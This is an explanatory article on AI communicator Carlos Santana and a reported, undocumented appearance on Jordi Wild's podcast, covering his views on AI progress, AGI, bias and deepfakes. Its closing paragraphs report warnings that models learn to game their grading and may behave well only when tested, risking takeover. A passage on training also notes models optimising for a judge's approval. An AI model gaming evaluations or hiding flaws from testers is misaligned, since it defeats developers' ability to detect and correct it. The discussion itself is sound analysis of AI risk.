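# Carlos Santana of Dot CSV on Jordi Wild's The Wild Project

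## What is this episode, and who are its host and guest?

Carlos Santana Vega, a Spanish teacher and computer engineer by training, explains artificial intelligence on Dot CSV, a Spanish-language YouTube channel. Jordi Wild is a Spanish YouTuber who hosts *The Wild Project*, a podcast of long interviews and news discussion that is one of the most popular in Spanish. The two supposedly met on Wild's show around 2023 to talk about how fast AI is advancing, when it might match people in all areas, and what could go wrong. No recording, directory entry or published description of such a conversation has surfaced, under Santana's own name or the channel's. The episode's number, date, title and length are therefore unknown, as is whether Santana spoke with Wild once, several times or at all.

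### Carlos Santana and Dot CSV

Santana, who is not the guitarist, was born in 1992 and comes from Las Palmas de Gran Canaria. According to Górriz (2026) in *Carlos Santana*, an interview for the newspaper Castellón Plaza, he studied computer engineering and business administration at the university in Las Palmas, then took a master's degree in data science in Helsinki. Data science is the extraction of useful information from large amounts of recorded data. Santana gives the example of a data scientist who uses records of a football team's past matches and every player's movements to work out which plays are most likely to win.

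Santana told Jot Down Kids (2022), a Spanish magazine for young readers, that he had wanted for some time to make videos about AI but could not make up his mind and dropped the idea. He came back to it in the summer of 2017, when he saw that the field was booming and that more and more people wanted to learn about it. His channel's name, Dot CSV, plays on both his initials and ".csv", a common file extension for tabular data.

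Dot CSV explains new developments in AI to people with no background in it, in enough depth that those who want to can start programming AI systems themselves. Its profile still carries its original promise to help viewers understand how "the next industrial revolution" works. Górriz noted that it had more than 900,000 followers by October 2026. Santana had been explaining AI to the public for about five years when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and made it a subject for general talk shows. *Episode 51* (2025) of the podcast from DaSCI, an Andalusian AI research institute, introduces him as one of Spain's leading AI communicators.

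Santana explains ideas by starting with something familiar. When asked in 2026 how AI differs from machine learning, he called AI an umbrella term for any machine ability that people would regard as intelligent, and used face recognition as the example. Programmers once tried to work out what makes a face recognisable and wrote those rules into the software. With machine learning, the software receives many examples and finds the patterns on its own. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculations loosely inspired by the brain. It is the branch behind the recent boom, and Santana added that when people say "AI" now, they mostly mean deep learning.

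He also likes to demonstrate what AI can do. Partway through the Jot Down Kids interview in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, he told readers to go back to the third question because an AI had written the answer. That answer, a bland paragraph on voice assistants, translation and film recommendations, does not stand out from the rest, and it made his point about machine-written text better than a definition would have.

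### Jordi Wild and *The Wild Project*

Jordi Wild is the stage name of Jorge Carrillo de Albornoz Torres, who comes from Manresa in Catalonia and turned 42 in 2026. He became known for El Rincón de Giorgio, a YouTube channel he started in 2013, featuring video games, black humour and, later, true crime. It has more than 12 million subscribers. He started *The Wild Project* in March 2020, modelling it on the American podcaster Joe Rogan's long, loosely structured conversations with almost anyone who has a story or a speciality.

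The podcast has two formats. Fanlore's *The Wild Project*, an entry in a fan-written wiki, describes a weekly "tertulia", in which Wild and a group of friends and colleagues discuss the news, and a weekly "1 vs 1", an interview with a well-known person or a specialist. The tertulias cover a wide range of stories. One from February 2024 covered the re-election of El Salvador's president, an airline that weighs its passengers, and the first brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink (The Wild Project, 2024). The interviews usually focus on one guest, such as a footballer, a novelist, a surgeon or a former soldier, though some episodes have two.

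Episodes in both formats are very long. They average 204 minutes, nearly three and a half hours, according to *The Wild Project* (2020), an entry in TheTVDB, a series database maintained by volunteers. Lengths vary a good deal. Audible lists two episodes from the same week of June 2024, an interview with a motorcycle traveller at 2 hours 39 minutes and a group discussion at 4 hours 23 minutes. For his 150th episode, in June 2022, Wild stayed on air for 25 hours.

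The podcast's YouTube channel has about 7.4 million subscribers, roughly eight times as many as Dot CSV. Its political weight became plain in the autumn of 2026, before Spain's general election. Mercadal Serrano (2026), in *El ‘efecto Wild Project’*, reported that the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and three rivals had all agreed to interviews, three of which took place. The article portrayed Wild as a former YouTube rascal who now wanted to guide a generation of voters. De Luis (2026), in *De hacer el cabra en YouTube a entrevistar al presidente del Gobierno*, compared the 4.38 million viewers Sánchez had drawn on *La Revuelta*, a talk show on state television, with the roughly 4.8 million YouTube views his interview with Wild had collected by 14 November. The two audiences are clearly similar in size, though the comparison somewhat overstates YouTube's, because a view count includes short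 and repeated plays and keeps growing.

In 2023, the show did not yet have party leaders as guests. Tones (2026) recalled in *Jordi Wild culmina su transformación en "el Joe Rogan español"* that Wild had also tried to get the main candidates on for that year's general election, but nothing came of it. The show was already big by then, having reached the top of Spotify's Spanish podcast chart in December 2021 and won the ESLAND award, a Spanish-language prize for online creators, for best talk show in both 2022 and 2023.

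Interviews and tertulias are numbered in a single sequence, so the number given for a Santana episode is fairly easy to check. By TheTVDB's count, the first three seasons had 75 episodes each and the fourth had 64, which places #225 in July 2023 and #289 in June 2024. Audible dates #289 to 22 June 2024. Episode #165, an interview with the journalist Juan Soto Ivars, came out on 28 October 2022 (The Wild Project, 2022), and #186, a tertulia, followed on 31 January 2023. Episode #244, with the footballer Ferran Torres, is dated 24 November 2023, and the Christmas special, #251, came out on 19 December (The Wild Project, 2023). At two episodes a week, the numbers for 2023 should run from about #180 to the low 250s.

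If the episode's number falls outside that span, either the number or the year is wrong. A missing number is weaker evidence of an error, because some specials never had one. Dates on audio platforms need more care. Audible dates both #133 and #221 of *The Wild Project* to 4 April 2025, although the season counts place them in 2022 and 2023, so that is probably when they were re-uploaded. Episode titles also tend to use a guest's online name, such as "Gafe423" or "Nico Ride Me Five", so the title is at least as likely to use "DotCSV" as "Carlos Santana".

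### What a long interview allows, and what it leaves unchecked

The show has had technology explainers before. In November 2021, The Wild Project (2021) hosted Nate Gentile, a computer engineer with a large YouTube channel. The episode's blurb lists the worldwide chip shortage, why the PlayStation 5 was so hard to buy, dangerous hackers, how quantum computers work, the best-value PC and Bill Gates's murky early days. These topics would be too scattered for a lecture, but they fit in a three-hour conversation because the host asks what a curious outsider would ask and the guest can answer without assuming any prior knowledge.

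The episode differs in degree from the lecture that Santana gave in November 2026 to more than 300 computing students and digital professionals, which was also a popular talk. *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves* (Universidad de Murcia, 2026) describes how he traced AI from systems that generate pictures, music and text to a technology present everywhere, and urged the audience to distinguish the promises of the moment from the real potential. A lecturer chooses the topics in advance and can assume that this audience knows what a neural network is. An interviewer can stop the guest at the first unfamiliar word, ask what he is personally afraid of, or raise a subject that no conference programme would include. For example, the blurb for a March 2024 conversation with the neurosurgeon Jesús Martín-Fernández included the questions of whether AIs could become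 sentient as people are and how neuroscience explains an exorcism (The Wild Project, 2024).

Precision suffers, as one of Santana's own explanations shows. When Jot Down Kids asked him how an AI learns to paint, he described a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One acts as a forger and produces images, and the other acts as a police officer and judges whether an image is real or fake. As the officer gets better at spotting fakes, the forger has to make better ones, so both improve. This is a very good explanation for a twelve-year-old, but Santana also has the forger study a pile of famous paintings. In the standard design, only the officer sees the paintings, and the forger learns entirely from how the officer's verdict shifts when the forgery changes slightly. Engineers at a lecture might well have questioned Santana's version, but readers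 of a children's magazine had no reason to, and neither would most listeners to a general podcast.

This slip is harmless, but a wrong figure for how fast AI is improving, or a confident date for a future breakthrough, would go unchallenged just as easily, and a listener would have trouble finding it again in three hours of speech. Wild's career has been in entertainment, so he is poorly placed to catch technical errors. Listeners disagree about how much he pushes back. In two 2021 reviews on Apple Podcasts' *The Wild Project* page, one listener praises him for letting guests speak freely, and another complains that he interrupts people who disagree with him.

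Wild has arranged for claims on his show to be challenged before. In 2024 he staged a debate between conspiracy theorists and defenders of science, where each side could answer the other. For the 2026 candidate interviews he arranged to have two fact-checking journalists on set, according to Qué!'s *Jordi Wild entrevista a cuatro candidatos políticos* (2026). The blurbs for the Gentile and Martín-Fernández episodes mention no such check. Fact-checkers would help less with AI than with politics, because they can look up an unemployment rate during an interview but not the year in which machines will match human intelligence. The useful way to check a forecast like that is to follow up by asking the guest exactly what they are predicting and how sure they are.

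### Four terms

A *language model* is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions. During training, it predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. Derivatives, from school calculus, show whether to raise or lower each number. A derivative measures how much one quantity changes when another changes a little; Santana's example is how far a pupil's grade would rise with one more hour of maths a day. If raising an internal number would increase the error, training lowers it slightly, and vice versa. This process repeats many times.

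*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Santana explained a similar idea, "strong" AI, by contrasting it with narrow AI. He said that a system that has learned to tell dogs from cats can't tell dragons from dinosaurs, whereas a single human brain learns to speak, cook and solve the day's Wordle. Some definitions of AGI include physical tasks such as cooking, while others include only work a person can do at a desk, and this difference can change the expected date of AGI by years.

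A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability, usually AGI. A useful timeline states the level, the date and preferably a probability, because "possible by 2030" and "more likely than not by 2030" are very different claims that sound similar in conversation.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In 2022 Santana described a small, everyday failure of alignment as an example of bias. For years Google Translate translated the English "doctor" as male and "nurse" as female, whatever the sentence meant. Nobody at Google had asked for this, but the system had learned the pattern from its training text.

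## What does Santana say about AI progress, AGI and the risks?

No recording of the Wild episode has surfaced, so this section draws on other sources for Santana's views, and none of them is evidence of what he told Wild. The fullest is his May 2022 interview with Jot Down Kids. The others are the description of an April 2024 talk, a November 2025 podcast, and an interview and a lecture from autumn 2026.

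### Why AI improved

In 2022 Santana told Jot Down Kids that the AI boom traced back to a competition. At the start of the 2010s, he said, neither universities nor industry took much interest in AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team then assembled a huge collection of images and challenged other teams to write software that could classify them. One team entered a neural network and won by a wide margin. That was in 2012, and the network's error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Santana said the field would not be where it is without Li, but that progress in any science rests on hundreds of people.

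His account is right about the data but leaves out the hardware. Neural networks were decades old by 2012, but the winning team had both Li's images and graphics cards fast enough to train a large network on them. The omission matters for forecasting because if progress depended on data alone, AI would stall once developers had used up the good data. With several inputs, more of one can partly make up for a shortage of another.

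AI's progress in language amazed Santana most. From one year to the next, he said, AI systems went from barely putting five words together to writing paragraph after paragraph in several languages, more eloquently than many people. He had not expected to see this so soon.

Some of his technical remarks soon became outdated. He called generative adversarial networks, the forger-and-police design, one of the most powerful tools ever developed for making images. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, an image generator that used a different method called diffusion. A diffusion system learns to remove noise from pictures, then makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Diffusion soon replaced adversarial networks in most image generators. Santana was more careful about quantum computers, saying that nobody knew whether they would speed up AI's algorithms.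 AI's progress since then has come on conventional chips.

### Is progress slowing down?

Santana made two predictions in the 2022 interview. One was that machines would write text that nobody could distinguish from a person's. This came true quickly. In January 2023, OpenAI released a tool for spotting machine-written text, but it caught only about a quarter of such text in the company's own tests. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July.

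His other prediction was that people would control software by talking to it. For example, he would tell his video editor to cut ten seconds or turn up the volume on the third track, without touching the mouse. He still held this view in October 2026, when Górriz used his remark that AI will make technology "much friendlier and more accessible" as a headline.

By then AI could do far more than follow one-line commands. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and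 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Between those two interviews, in November 2025, Santana was the guest on a podcast recorded at a congress on AI in Andalusia. The published description, DaSCI's *AI, Beyond the Hype* (2025), lists the questions discussed but not his answers. Several questions were about whether the boom would last.

One was whether AI was approaching the "productivity plateau". The phrase probably comes from the consultancy Gartner, whose "hype cycle" describes how a new technology passes through inflated expectations and disappointment before people settle into using it. The plateau is the last stage, and it means that the technology works well enough to become routine, not that it has stagnated.

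The podcast also covered the possibility of an "AI winter" and of a funding bubble. AI winters are periods when funders lose patience with the field, as they did in the mid-1970s and late 1980s. In a bubble, investors put in more money than the eventual profits can justify. A bubble can burst without the technology failing. The crash of 2000 ruined many internet companies, but internet use kept growing every year. METR's figures are therefore good evidence that capabilities did not level off in the year after the podcast, but very weak evidence of whether investors will get their money back.

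DaSCI also lists a "technical wall" of "unverifiable problems", such as software architecture and creative writing, that AI must get past to keep scaling. The difficulty comes from how developers train models to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can often check the answers. But a software architecture may look fine for years before its flaws show, and a short story has no correct answer. Developers can have people or other AI models judge such work, though the model may then learn to produce work that the judge rates highly instead of work that is good.

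So far the wall has not stopped progress. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. However, the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, so AI may not handle a 27-hour job in architecture or fiction equally well.

In 2026 Santana told Górriz that people are not very good at predicting the future but are good at adapting, and quickly come to treat what is new as ordinary. He thought this kept them from noticing how fast AI was advancing. If you extrapolate the pace of recent years, he said, you know that the world is going to change a great deal.

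There is some tension here, because extrapolating is also a way of predicting the future. METR's trend shows how much a forecast depends on the assumed rate. A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year, so 27 hours would become about 270 within twelve months, or nearly seven working weeks. If the doubling time suddenly tripled, the figure would be only about 58 hours after a year. That difference matters a lot to anyone planning a business, but it doesn't affect Santana's conclusion, since he claimed only that there would be great change and gave no date or rate.

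Santana seems to think that people pay too much attention to the latest AI announcement and too little to the trend. The titles of his recent appearances can make him sound like a sceptic. The 2025 podcast was called "AI, Beyond the Hype", and his lecture in Murcia a year later had almost the same title. According to *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves*, he encouraged the audience to get past their initial astonishment at a technology that had become part of daily life. But less than a month before the lecture, Górriz had published Santana's remarks about how much the world would change. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Santana had tried to create some of that astonishment himself by slipping an AI-written answer into an interview.

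### AGI

None of these sources gives a date for AGI. In 2022, Santana called "strong" AI a much-desired goal that people were working on. For him, versatility made an AI strong.

Santana's example of narrow AI, the classifier of dogs and cats, was already a little out of date. In January 2021 OpenAI had published CLIP, a system trained on 400 million captioned pictures that could sort images into whatever categories a user typed in. Language models make the distinction between narrow and general AI even less clear, since one model can translate, summarise and write programs. Versatility is a matter of degree, so a definition based on it has to specify how many tasks a system must manage and how well.

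Two recent forecasts show how much this can matter. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sees a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated that full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after it.

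These forecasts are more than a decade apart, but both could be right. An AI might match a typical person at mental work in 2027 and still need many years, and many robots, before it could take over every job. Santana's list of human skills includes cooking. If a strong AI has to physically cook, his definition implies a later date than Legg's, but if he meant only the planning and learning involved, the date could be about the same.

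The difference may not matter much for his larger view, because he expects enormous change even without AGI. His channel's profile compares AI to the industrial revolution, and so does the description of a talk he gave at a customer-service event, Sabio's *Disrupt 2024 Madrid* (2024). The description presents AI as a technology capable of transforming science, medicine, the economy and education, with "positive and negative changes". The steam engine could do only a few things, and it still remade the economy. The comparison is less useful for predicting what happens if AGI does arrive, because AGI might be able to improve its own design, which a steam engine could not do.

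When Jot Down Kids asked Santana whether we would ever see a conscious AI, he said he was inclined to say no, calling it "quite improbable", though the field had surprised him before. He said AI had made spectacular progress, but none of it was leading towards consciousness, which he considered very different from intelligence. Elsewhere in the interview he compared neural networks to aeroplanes, which were inspired by birds but don't fly the way birds do. By the same reasoning, a machine could do what a brain does without having whatever makes a brain conscious.

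He then asked how we could know if someone had built a conscious AI. That question weakens his own answer, because if there is no way to tell whether a machine is conscious, it is hard to be sure that the field isn't getting closer to building one. His distinction between intelligence and consciousness is more convincing than his estimate of the odds.

### The risks

In 2022, Santana explained bias more fully than any other danger. He asked readers to imagine a chest surgeon with twenty years' experience who saves a patient after a seven-hour operation, and guessed that most of them had pictured a man. AI systems learn the same assumptions from their training data. He added that translation programs also help perpetuate the assumption when they always make the doctor male.

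He proposed that developers design algorithms to be neutral and objective, and that they test how their systems affect people. The first remedy doesn't fit well with his own explanation, because if the bias is in the data, a neutral algorithm will still learn it. Google dealt with the problem in its translator by offering both a masculine and a feminine version, which was a deliberate decision about what the output should look like. Testing is the better remedy because it can reveal a bias that nobody intended.

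More generally, he said that society has to consider a disruptive technology's threats as well as its opportunities, and he wanted well-defined ethical frameworks that everyone working in AI would accept. But companies can gain an advantage by not accepting them. A law binds those companies too, though it can fall behind the technology. DaSCI's 2025 description lists as a topic why generative AI has made the European Union's AI Act "obsolete". That word is too strong, because although the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT, legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models before adopting it in 2024.

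The same podcast covered deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, and whether detecting them would be "a lost battle against open-source models". A company that runs its own image generator can put a hidden mark in all its output, but anyone who can download and alter a model can remove the marking. Better detectors may not help for long either. As with Santana's forger and police officer, a forger with access to the detector can keep practising until the fakes get through. It may be easier to prove that a real photograph is real, for instance by having the camera sign it digitally, than to catch every fake.

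Another topic was which human abilities AI will weaken and which it will strengthen. The description leaves open the possibility that people could both become dependent on AI and achieve more because of it. Programming is a good example. In 2022 Santana told young readers that learning to program means learning two skills: how to break a problem into parts and work out a procedure for solving it, and how to write that procedure in a language a computer can run. AI can now do much of the writing. People still need the first skill to tell an AI what to build and to notice when it has built the wrong thing, but they have usually learned it by writing a lot of code themselves. If beginners stop doing that, they may not learn enough to check the AI's work.

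Santana also expected people to form closer emotional ties with machines. When asked for a believable portrayal of AI, he chose the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, and "Be Right Back", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a widow talks to an imitation of her dead partner. The voice assistants of the time were poor, so he did not think the writers had studied chatbots rigorously. He thought AI had caught up with the fiction. He did not call this trend a danger, although both stories are unhappy.

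The 2022 interview did not cover loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This is now one of the main disputes about AI risk. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

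Cristian Canton, who leads AI research at Spain's National Supercomputing Centre and used to work on AI at Meta, disagrees. He told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that AI is "not going to kill us all" and that the real risk is that people with bad intentions will misuse it. There is a reasonable case for this view. Misuse requires only a capable tool and someone willing to do harm, both of which are common, while a takeover requires an AI that pursues its own aims and can stop people from interfering.

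Santana's translation example doesn't fully fit either view. It is a small version of the problem that worries Christiano, and since nobody at Google meant any harm, it shows that misuse can't be the only risk. But correction worked in this case, because people noticed the error, Google changed the program, and the program did nothing to prevent the change. Christiano's warning depends on such correction no longer working. A model that has learned to score well without doing what its developers want might also learn to behave well whenever they test it, and then they wouldn't know there was anything to fix.
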